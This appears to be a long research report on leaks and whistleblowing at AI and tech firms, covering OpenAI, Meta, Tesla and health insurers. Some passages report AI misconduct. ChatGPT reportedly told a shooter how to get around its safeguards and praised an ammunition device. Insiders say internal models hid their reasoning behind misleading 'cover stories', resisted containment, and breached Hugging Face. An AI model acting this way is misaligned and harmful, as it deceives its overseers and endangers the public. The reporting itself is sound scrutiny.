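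According to O'Leary, OpenAI had worked with experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so the disclosure cannot have caused all of the change. Global News asked exactly when the new rules had taken effect and got no answer. If they were in place before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might have found hers. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked the company to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year.

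It is harder to say whether OpenAI should report more users to the police. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, called for companies to be more open about their practices instead. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so even if its reviewers rarely made mistakes, they would send police to many people who had been writing fiction or venting anger. An employee who had gone to the police in June 2025 without permission would have faced the same uncertainty, and would also have risked exposing a stranger's private conversations.

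No regulator had the power to decide for OpenAI whether to alert the police. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

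Officials struggled to obtain the underlying records even after the attack. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner, who has some legal power over companies, ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

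By November, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits in California from victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district. One plaintiff, whose wife was killed at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who under California law must protect people threatened by a patient. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

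Another disclosure, published by *Mother Jones* in the autumn, made it harder for OpenAI to keep the chats secret. Citing unnamed sources, the magazine printed extracts and reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its own safeguards and had praised an ammunition device she had made. On 3 December a federal judge ordered OpenAI to release the logs on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. She called the company's request to seal everything "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already made many of the conversations public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs will let people check the magazine's account of what ChatGPT said, but the plaintiffs would need internal messages or sworn testimony to show what OpenAI's reviewers told their managers.

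### The memos about Sam Altman

In April 2026, The New Yorker published a long investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Unlike most reporting on frontier companies, it relied heavily on documents. According to Tech Brew's summary, the reporters had memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he led safety work there. One of Sutskever's memos lists what he saw as Sam Altman's consistent patterns of behaviour, starting with "Lying". Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

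Sutskever and Amodei had both worked closely with Altman, so they were in a position to know. They also had reasons to be hostile. Sutskever belonged to the board that removed Altman in November 2023, and Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Amodei wrote his notes before Anthropic existed, which makes commercial rivalry a less likely motive, but he may still have recorded only his side of a quarrel. An authentic memo proves that its author made an accusation at the time, but a reader would need the records behind the accusation to prove it true.

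One episode in Amodei's notes is specific enough to check. OpenAI's charter included a promise, sometimes called "merge and assist", to stop competing with another developer that came close to building artificial general intelligence safely, and to help it instead. According to the notes, Amodei made this his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, then found as the deal was closing that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. If the contract contains that veto, the promise was much weaker than the charter implied.

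Farrow and Marantz also reported on OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which studied how to keep highly capable AI under control. They reported that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI could refute these figures by publishing its records of computer use.

Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". He said OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning work to prevent AI from destroying humanity, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." In these remarks, neither Altman nor the representative addressed the accusation of dishonesty or the figures for computing power.

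Much of the story was already known. According to AIWI, the journalist Keach Hagey had reported a year earlier that executives had gathered dozens of examples of Altman's alleged lies, supported by screenshots. In one, Altman told the board that the legal department had approved the release of GPT-4 Turbo, but a company lawyer denied it. Jan Leike, who helped lead the superalignment team, wrote publicly when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Readers can easily confuse the memos with "The OpenAI Files", a report that two watchdog groups published in June 2025. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) explains that, despite its name, the report mostly compiled earlier news stories, lawsuits and public statements.

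The memos therefore added detail and contemporary evidence to an already public accusation. They dealt mainly with how people ran the company and much less with faults in a particular model. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that some board members had seen the memos as proof that Altman should not lead OpenAI. The board had the power to remove him and did, but it reinstated him within a week. An independent investigation followed but produced no written report, so there was no official account to compare with the memos. Outside the company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could examine whether OpenAI's nonprofit was keeping to its charitable purpose, but no AI regulator was responsible for checking whether a safety team had received the computers it was promised.

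### Fears about unreleased models

The memos describe decisions OpenAI had made years earlier, but in November 2026 insiders described models the public had not yet seen. Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

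Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, over three times as many as the Financial Times had for its story on testing. But Mills says little about where they worked. Some were outside the companies, and it is unclear how many had used the models. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so these sources cannot establish what share of the companies' thousands of staff agree with them.

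Mills quotes no internal document or test result and names no model. This lack of detail matters most for the sources' claim that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and companies read this text to catch a model that plans to break a rule. A company could measure deception by giving a model tasks on which it can cheat and counting how often its written reasoning conceals the cheating. Without such details, readers cannot tell whether the models do this in one test out of ten or one out of 10,000, or whether the tests resembled ordinary use.

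The evidence readers can check is about the models' capabilities. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and unreleased models also breached Hugging Face. These events confirm that the companies have very capable models in-house and that containment has failed at least once, but not that employees generally consider the models too dangerous to release.

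OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed the sources' central claim, and leaders at both companies had already made similar statements in public. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research had quoted a warning by Amodei that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The new information was that staff feared executives would put profit first, and that some staff opposed further training.

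Anthropic's reply also identifies a weakness in some insiders' preferred remedy of keeping the strongest models inside the companies. Staff would still use those models, and a model can cause harm from inside a company, as Hugging Face discovered. Outsiders could no longer test the models, so they would depend even more on what insiders chose to disclose.

Officials mostly influence how AI models are released. In June 2026, The Information described limited previews as a "new normal" after the Trump administration's confrontation with Anthropic. It cited two people who said Altman had told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. Such a delay does not restrict what a company does with a model before anyone outside can use it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but it gives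 no official the power to make a company stop using a model.

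## What decides whether a document gets out?

If AI companies keep their strongest models in-house, what the public learns about them will depend on how many employees can see the evidence and how willing each is to disclose it. In a simple model, n people can see a document, and each discloses it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it secret is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the document gets out is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a document with five readers has about a 5% chance of getting out, and one with fifty readers has about a 39% chance. With 1,000 readers, a leak is almost certain.

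The 1% figure is only an illustration. Nobody has measured p, and it must be far lower for most documents, because large companies hold many widely read files that never leak.

Colleagues also don't decide independently. They have the same managers, sign similar contracts and hear the same news, so a scandal can make all of them more willing to talk, and a dismissal can frighten them all. Suppose p is 10% for one document in ten, because its contents are alarming, and zero for the rest. The average is still 1%, but a document picked at random with fifty readers now has only about a 10% chance of getting out, because nearly all the alarming documents leak and none of the others do. Each reader may also wait for someone else to act, or one person's decision may encourage the rest. A single person can take thousands of documents, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook, so a large leak may result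 from only one decision.

A company that restricts access lowers n, and probably p as well, since each of five readers knows that she will be an obvious suspect. If p falls from 1% to 0.2% when the company cuts the readers from fifty to five, the chance of a leak drops from 39% to about 1%. The effect also depends on who loses access, since removing one worried safety researcher could reduce the risk far more than removing 45 people who would never have leaked. Modest cuts barely reduce the chance that a widely read document leaks. At a p of 1%, going from 1,000 readers to 500 still leaves a 99% chance that it gets out.

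### What makes a person willing to disclose

Ignoring an internal complaint probably raises p. Like many of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, most of the six named insiders from AI and technology companies in AIWI's *Case Studies* tried internal channels before going outside. Neither collection can show how many leaks a good internal system would prevent, because complaints that managers resolve rarely become public.

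The law can lower p, because a source may face a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement or a police search for stolen files, and may not know which disclosures the law protects. Money matters more at a private AI company than at most employers, since much of an employee's pay comes as shares that she can't sell until the company arranges a sale. A foreign employee may also lose the right to stay in the country. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. She therefore has a strong reason to stay quiet, even if a colleague who is a citizen would take the risk. Nobody knows how many people have stayed quiet for this reason.

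Support for sources makes disclosure more likely. AIWI puts insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free, and lists organisations that help with legal costs. The Signals Network, one of its partners, advises people to seek legal help as early as possible, even if they intend to stay anonymous. A lawyer may also persuade a source to leave out material that would harm customers or identify her.

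### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used employees' shares to discourage them from criticising the company after they left. The Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that the company's exit agreement barred departing staff from criticising OpenAI for life, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all the shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, confirmed that he had given up a large sum to leave without signing.

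People who signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements became personally liable, without limit, for any harm they later caused to the company's finances or reputation, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that dates the agreements to at least 2017.

Five days after Piper's article, Vox published a second investigation, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases, OpenAI had given people seven days to sign and resisted when they asked for more time to consult a lawyer. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, the company warned him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, in which staff of a private company can sell their shares. Shares he couldn't sell would be of little use to him, so OpenAI could have punished him this way and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

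Sam Altman had apologised the day after the first article and said he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their shares. The incorporation papers of the company that managed the equity, which Altman had signed in April 2023, contained similar powers. His signature doesn't prove that he read every clause, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge.

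On 23 May, six days after Piper's article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The ban remained in agreements where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

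The release covered criticism, so OpenAI could presumably still sue a former employee who handed over confidential files. But it made open dissent less risky. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them file a brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Under the old terms, they might have lost their shares for doing so.

Whistleblowers also alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any government reward for reporting (Law360, *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, 2024). Asking for consent would have alerted the company to a report before any official saw it. In a letter to Altman, US Senator Grassley (2024) asked how many such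 requests OpenAI had received since 2023 and whether it had allowed the disclosures.

### Tracing a leak with ChatGPT

In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the model, which can search internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. The model looks for files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them.

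A long list of people who had access to a leaked file is not much help to an investigator, but a second story can shorten it. Suppose 200 people could open the file behind one article and 150 could open the file behind another, but only 12 could open both. If the same person leaked both, she is one of the 12, and the other 11 may come under suspicion even though they are innocent. Comparing access lists is less useful when a source passes on what she heard in an unrecorded meeting, so the method may encourage sources to talk to reporters without giving them documents.

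The account of the tool came from one person familiar with it, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The report alone could deter employees from leaking, because they can't tell how good the tool is. Anonymous disclosures have continued, though. AIWI counted 16 about AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026, more than the named cases it had documented from nearly a decade. Both counts depend on which stories AIWI chose to include, and most of the anonymous disclosures came before The Information's report, so they can't show whether the tool has had any effect.

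### What Lukasz Krupski paid

Tesla was watching Lukasz Krupski more than two years before he gave its files to Handelsblatt. In 2019 he burned his hands pulling a burning component out of a car near customers, and Elon Musk thanked him by email and invited further suggestions. Krupski replied that the service area contained flammable items and lacked fire extinguishers. Within weeks he noticed monitoring software on his work laptop, according to AIWI, and his manager told him the emails had caused problems with Musk. Tesla moved him to a less visible job and formally sanctioned him. He also faced ostracism and threats of violence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Lukasz Krupski wins retaliation case against Tesla*. He went on sick leave in 2020, and Tesla dismissed him in December 2021, a month after he reported to US regulators.

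After Handelsblatt asked Tesla for comment in 2023, the company identified the main source and took him to court. On 1 June, police searched his home and seized almost all his electronic devices. Tesla also obtained an injunction barring him from sharing its data with anyone, including regulators. A Norwegian court lifted the injunction in July 2024 because he was a whistleblower. His lawyer said the case confirmed that such injunctions can't silence whistleblowers on matters of public interest, even if they had no permission to access the data, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Norwegian court recognises Lukasz Krupski as a whistleblower*.

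In December 2024 he won again, when a court found that Tesla had unlawfully retaliated against him. It awarded him 150,000 kroner (about £10,000), less than his lawyers had sought for lost earnings and pension, and ordered Tesla to pay nearly 2 million kroner towards his legal costs. At the end of 2025 an appeal court ordered Tesla to delete the information gathered in the search of his home, but Krupski was still unemployed and raising money from the public to live on. Someone deciding whether to follow his example would have to consider the years of litigation as well as the verdicts.

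Not every source suffers as much. Shane Jones, who warned publicly in 2024 that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures, was still working at Microsoft in March 2026, according to AIWI. Several other whistleblowers in its collection have founded nonprofits. But they are well-known people who attracted public support, which is hard for an anonymous source to do.

### How companies adapt

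A company can also prevent leaks by recording less. The model covers only problems that have been written down, so its result has to be multiplied by the probability that someone writes the problem down. If staff record half as many problems, half as many can leak, however many people have access. Tesla's rule that staff give customers certain findings only verbally had a similar effect, although staff still kept their own records.

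The best evidence that a company changed its research after a leak is about Meta. In September 2025, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the safety of Meta's virtual reality headsets. Six current and former employees had given Congress thousands of pages of supporting documents.

After Haugen's disclosures, according to *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Meta locked down the internal groups where staff had shared their work, which made it very hard for teams to share data. Researchers studying sensitive subjects had to show an assigned lawyer their plans, data and reports at every stage. Sattizahn said that Meta stopped some studies, softened or removed findings, and had outside contractors keep reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

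In one of Sattizahn's early studies, 44% of headset users reported harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Such harm had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Sattizahn said Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

Cayce Savage worked at Meta from 2019 to 2023. In 2022 she began studying whether its virtual reality software was safe for children, and for a time she was the only researcher dedicated to that question. She said she was told not to investigate what kinds of harm children experienced. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025), she recalled the company telling researchers that new restrictions were for their own protection, so that they would not be part of any future "leaks". She doubted that she could have published her early 2022 reports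 a year later. She could not tell senators what percentage of children came to harm, because "Meta would not allow me to conduct this research".

Several senators described the restrictions in more detail in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, which Senator Blackburn's office (2025) published. Under Meta's "Social Issues Protocol", research on subjects such as suicide, bullying and eating disorders needed extra review. Researchers could not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. Some researchers turned to customer reviews in Meta's app store instead, where they found complaints about underage users and paedophiles. The reviews were public, but they can't show how common the problems were.

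### Meta's denial and the courts

Meta called the central claims "nonsense", MyJoyOnline reported. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said the claims relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues at its virtual reality division since early 2022. She also denied any blanket ban on research about children under 13.

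Sattizahn (2025) replied in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that the six never claimed there was such a ban, and that they had carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. The number of studies shows that Meta did not abandon safety research, but not whether lawyers kept the most important questions out of those studies. Meta said its lawyers never edited results, but Sattizahn said they had edited nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. Comparing drafts from before and after legal review could show who is right.

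The dispute over deleted evidence will be harder to settle. Sattizahn said that Meta had ordered researchers to erase evidence that underage children in Germany received demands for sex acts and nude photographs in virtual reality. According to TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?*, Lever said that privacy law required the company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn replied that the law did not apply, because researchers had neither interviewed the younger child nor collected identifying details, and that the child's mother had consented anyway. The recording would probably settle much of this if it still existed.

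Some evidence from outside the group of six supports the claim about lawyers. In October 2025 Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised staff to "remove", "block", "button up" or "limit" parts of research on harm to teenagers, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Attorney-client privilege normally keeps a company's conversations with its lawyers confidential, but it doesn't cover advice used to further a crime or fraud. Williams applied that exception and ordered Meta to hand over the communications. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) notes that she did not decide whether staff had followed the advice. Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

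Other judges have been less willing to order such conversations disclosed. In January 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users, according to Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reported that in June a federal magistrate judge also kept the lawyers' messages about a disputed slide deck confidential, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck. Those versions may be more useful than the messages for checking Sattizahn's account, since they could show what changed. In July an appeals court left Williams's order in place because it was not a "clear and indisputable" error, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). It is much easier for an order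 to meet that standard than to be found correct.

Haugen's leak was probably not the only reason for Meta's restrictions. State attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effects on young people that autumn, and any company expecting lawsuits has a reason to be careful about what staff write. Corporate lawyers have a 2023 guide called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell", which a U.S. Chamber of Commerce brief in the Washington case cites. A company that had never had a leak might still follow that advice, because a court can compel it to produce its internal documents.

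The restrictions did not stop the six from disclosing what they knew, and may have been their main grievance. In the model, Meta reduced n but raised p among the researchers who were left. But much of what the six disclosed was about how Meta controlled research. They could say less about how often children were harmed, because Meta had not allowed anyone to measure it.

OpenAI may have become more cautious too, though the evidence is only about what it publishes, not what it studies. According to AIWI, four people told WIRED in 2025 that the company had grown more guarded about releasing research on AI's negative economic effects, and at least two researchers left.

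### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep many documents secret, and users' privacy is perhaps the strongest. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and every employee who can open those conversations could misuse them. EVMagz reported that the Tesla leak also exposed private details of customers and staff, and contracts with business partners. Krupski had been alarmed that a service technician could see so much, and the poor security that let him copy the safety complaints was one of the faults he wanted to expose.

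Trade secrets also need protection. A competitor who obtained a description of how a company trained its latest model could copy in weeks what had taken years of expensive experiments. Some safety documents are also dangerous to release. For example, a report on how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone else do the same.

Espionage is a particular concern for frontier AI companies because a spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could run the model without the company's safeguards. To prevent this, a company has to limit who can open important files, record who opens them and investigate unusual downloads. Any system good enough to catch a spy will probably catch some whistleblowers too, because a security team that sees an employee copying hundreds of files at night can't tell at first whether she is working for a foreign government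 or preparing a complaint to a regulator.

These reasons don't justify every restriction equally. An employee doesn't need the model's weights to report that her company skipped a safety test, and she rarely needs users' names. OpenAI's ban on criticism went well beyond protecting secrets, since former staff could have broken it by repeating public facts. Privacy law may require Meta to delete a recording of a child, but the company could have kept an anonymous count of how many parents described the same kind of abuse.

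## How accurate are leaks?

A document that leaks despite these restrictions can still mislead readers. A real memo may be out of date, and a reporter may misread an accurate one. It helps to ask separately whether a leaked document is genuine, whether it is complete and current, whether it means what news reports claimed, and whether it describes real use or only a test. The answers vary widely between the main cases. CVS gave its papers to the Senate and nobody leaked them, but its objections could apply to almost any leak.

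| Case | Genuine? | Complete and current? | Did it mean what reports claimed? | Real use or a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Watson slides | Yes. IBM did not call them fake | No. Reporters saw parts of two presentations, about a year old | Mostly. They recorded unsafe advice, but no harm to a patient | Disputed |
| naviHealth's 1% target | Yes. The company explained the target | Partly. The papers gave goals for two years | Partly. The target applied to a whole caseload, not to each patient | Real use |
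| Facebook's Instagram research | Yes. Facebook published two slide decks | Disputed. Facebook said the Journal left out favourable answers | Partly. "One in three" applied only to girls who already had body-image problems | Real users, but only their opinions |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Yes. Meta confirmed them | Yes, until Meta removed passages | Yes, for what Meta allowed, but not for how often bots did it | Rules for products in use |
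| Meta's scam advertising papers | Yes. Meta disputed their meaning | Disputed. Meta called them selective | Partly. The 10% of revenue was a rough estimate | Real use |
| Robbie Miller's email at Uber | Yes. The Information published it | Yes. He sent it five days before the crash | Partly. Investigators also found poor supervision, but Uber's records list far fewer crashes | Test cars on public roads |
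| Cruise's safety assessments | Apparently. Cruise disputed their meaning | Partly. Cruise said it had fixed one fault | Partly. The risks were estimates, not counts | Both |
| Tesla Files | Yes. Dozens of customers and employees confirmed entries | No. The complaints stop in March 2022 | Partly. They were complaints, not proven defects | Real use |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Yes. OpenAI withdrew the terms | Yes | Yes, though OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares | Real contracts |
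| CVS's papers | Yes. CVS supplied them | Partly. Some were old or drafts | Partly. CVS never used some of the tools | Both |
| Food delivery "desperation score" | No | – | – | Neither |

Only the food delivery paper was forged, so arguments about published leaks are mostly about how to read them. Forgeries could still be common among leaks overall. Editors had checked most of the other documents before publishing them, and nobody counts the fakes that newsrooms reject.

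### Was Watson's unsafe advice only a test?

Memorial Sloan Kettering, the hospital that trained Watson, said it believed the unsafe recommendations in IBM's slides came from system testing and had not gone to actual patients. It called this "an important distinction", according to Advisory Board. If the hospital was right, no doctor received Watson's advice to give bevacizumab to a bleeding man.

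The software could still have been dangerous. Hospitals were already using Watson when IBM's managers saw the slides in the summer of 2017. The hospital's statement doesn't settle whether IBM had tested the version those hospitals had or an unreleased one. If it was the version in use, a doctor with a similar patient could have received the same advice. Otherwise, IBM might have caught the mistake in time.

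IBM, which was in a better position to know, said the story was not "an accurate or timely representation" and pointed to 11 software releases in the past year, according to *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018). Those releases may have fixed the problem, but in the statement Morris quotes, IBM did not name any error they had corrected.

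The opening of STAT's story, which KFF Health News reprinted in *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, attributes the examples of unsafe advice to customers as well as IBM specialists, so it's less likely that all of them came from IBM's testing. But this attribution doesn't prove that a patient received the advice, because customers ran tests too, as the Danish hospital did with its own cases.

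Other outlets can also introduce mistakes when they summarise a leak. Morris wrote that the allegations were two years old, although the slides were only about 13 months old. Morris also wrote that no patients had been harmed, based only on the lack of any recorded harm.

### CVS's drafts and old papers

CVS complained that many of the documents in the Senate's report on denied care were outdated. A spokesperson said others were drafts or came from internal deliberations and did not reflect final decisions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*.

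CVS was partly right, and much of the evidence is in the report. In 2019 the company tested a model that could approve admissions automatically. A setting meant to maximise savings saved about $3.6 million in the test. A setting meant to maximise approvals lost more than $400,000 because it made more "mistakes", CVS's term for approving requests that its staff thought they should have denied. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, CVS did not use these models to decide on admissions in the years the report covers. It introduced one in May 2023, only for skilled nursing facilities, and never introduced another that would have predicted appeals. The 2019 presentation therefore did not show how CVS treated patients that year.

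The objection is much weaker against CVS's calculation that it saved $660 million by denying inpatient care. That number describes what happened in 2018, so its accuracy doesn't depend on whether a plan went ahead or on how old the figure is. CVS also cited a perfect score in a recent Medicare audit, but that audit tested compliance with 2024 rules and could not show how the company behaved between 2019 and 2022.

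Fierce Healthcare's summary was less careful than the Senate's. It described the model for maximising approvals as "too catastrophic for the bottom line", although the loss in the test was tiny compared with what CVS saved through denials. Readers could catch this exaggeration because the Senate had published its report, but with a leak they often have only the news story.

A genuine document may also record one employee's mistake. UnitedHealthcare rejected the implication in one of its own slides that nH Predict decided on admissions, and Senate staff could not establish who had typed the notes under the slide or for whom. An unsigned note like this is weak evidence of company policy unless other records support it.

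### The Instagram surveys

In its story on Instagram and teenage girls, the Wall Street Journal quoted a 2019 Facebook slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook's head of research objected that the figure covered only girls who had said they were struggling with body image. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) reports that 22% of those girls said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other 11 problems on the slide, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

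Raychoudhury was right about whom the figure covered, but Facebook's own researchers had written the misleading sentence as a headline for their colleagues. The Journal did mention that the slide summarised research on girls who experience these issues.

Facebook then published two of the slide decks with its own notes. *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* calls the causal language in one of the Facebook researchers' headlines "myopic" and rejects the study's stated objectives. Facebook had an obvious motive to play down the research after the leak, but its criticisms of the method are specific. Fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries had answered the questions on body image. The sample was not random, and even with a random sample of 150, a result of 32% would have a margin of error of about 7 or 8 percentage points.

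The Journal's figures on suicidal thoughts (13% in Britain and 6% in the United States) came from a larger survey of 2,605 teenagers. Raychoudhury replied that those who traced such thoughts to Instagram made up about 1% of everyone in the survey, or roughly 26 people. Both descriptions are accurate, but the Journal's is more useful for understanding teenagers already in distress, and Facebook's for judging how common the problem was among those surveyed.

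The complaint about small samples doesn't apply to all the leaked research. According to Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, Facebook surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries for one study, and 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's. But making these comparisons doesn't necessarily mean the girls were harmed. The leak is much stronger evidence that Facebook's researchers had warned colleagues about Instagram than of how many girls Instagram had hurt.

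### The "90% error rate"

The best-known number about nH Predict comes from a lawsuit rather than from naviHealth's leaked documents. The estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and their *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company knew its model had "a 90% error rate". The lawyers base this figure on their claim that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They allege that reversal rate "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but has not yet proved.

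The complaint also states that patients appeal roughly 0.2% of denials, so the 90% applies only to those. If UnitedHealth issued 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980, so the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998.

If patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of those appeals, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between *a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*). With *a* at 0.2% and *r* at 90%, that share could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, so readers can infer almost nothing from the two percentages about how often UnitedHealth wrongly denied care.

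The figures describe different patients. The lawyers took the 0.2% from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which covers policies people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, not Medicare Advantage. Those customers appealed 90,599 of more than 48 million denied claims, or about 0.2%, and insurers upheld 59% of the appealed denials, according to AIS Health's *ACA Marketplace Plans Deny Over 16% of In-Network Claims in 2021* (2023). Patients therefore won about 41% of these appeals.

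In June 2026, the health department's inspector general published better figures, covering 19 Medicare Advantage insurers' decisions on admission to skilled nursing facilities during one month of 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Out of every 1,000 denials, then, 171 were overturned and 820 were never appealed. The share that were wrong is between 17.1% and 99.1%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The minimum is far more informative than 0.18%, but it applies to refused admissions, while the lawsuit is mainly about stays that were cut short.

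Both calculations assume that every appeal is decided correctly. Insurers decide many appeals themselves, and they may reverse a denial that wasn't a mistake, for example because a doctor has sent in missing records. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Nearly all of those denials may have been wrong, or the company may have preferred paying to arguing. The Senate staff suggested that insurers may also concede before a case reaches an outside reviewer, because their public quality ratings can fall if the reviewer overturns too many denials. Insurers can also reject appeals that should succeed. UnitedHealth rejected the Lokken family's appeal even though, according to the complaint, his physical therapist's notes recorded weakness and limited movement. Without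 the assumption that appeals are decided correctly, the appeal figures alone can't rule out any share of wrong denials from zero to 100%.

The nature of the unappealed denials is also hard to guess. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case 95% is too high for the rest. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. Overturn rates also vary by type of care. Insurers overturned only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA).

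A better method is to have doctors review a sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general used this method to reach the figure of 13% for 2019. That figure covers many kinds of care and is not specific to nH Predict, but it shows that the share of wrong denials can differ widely from the share of successful appeals.

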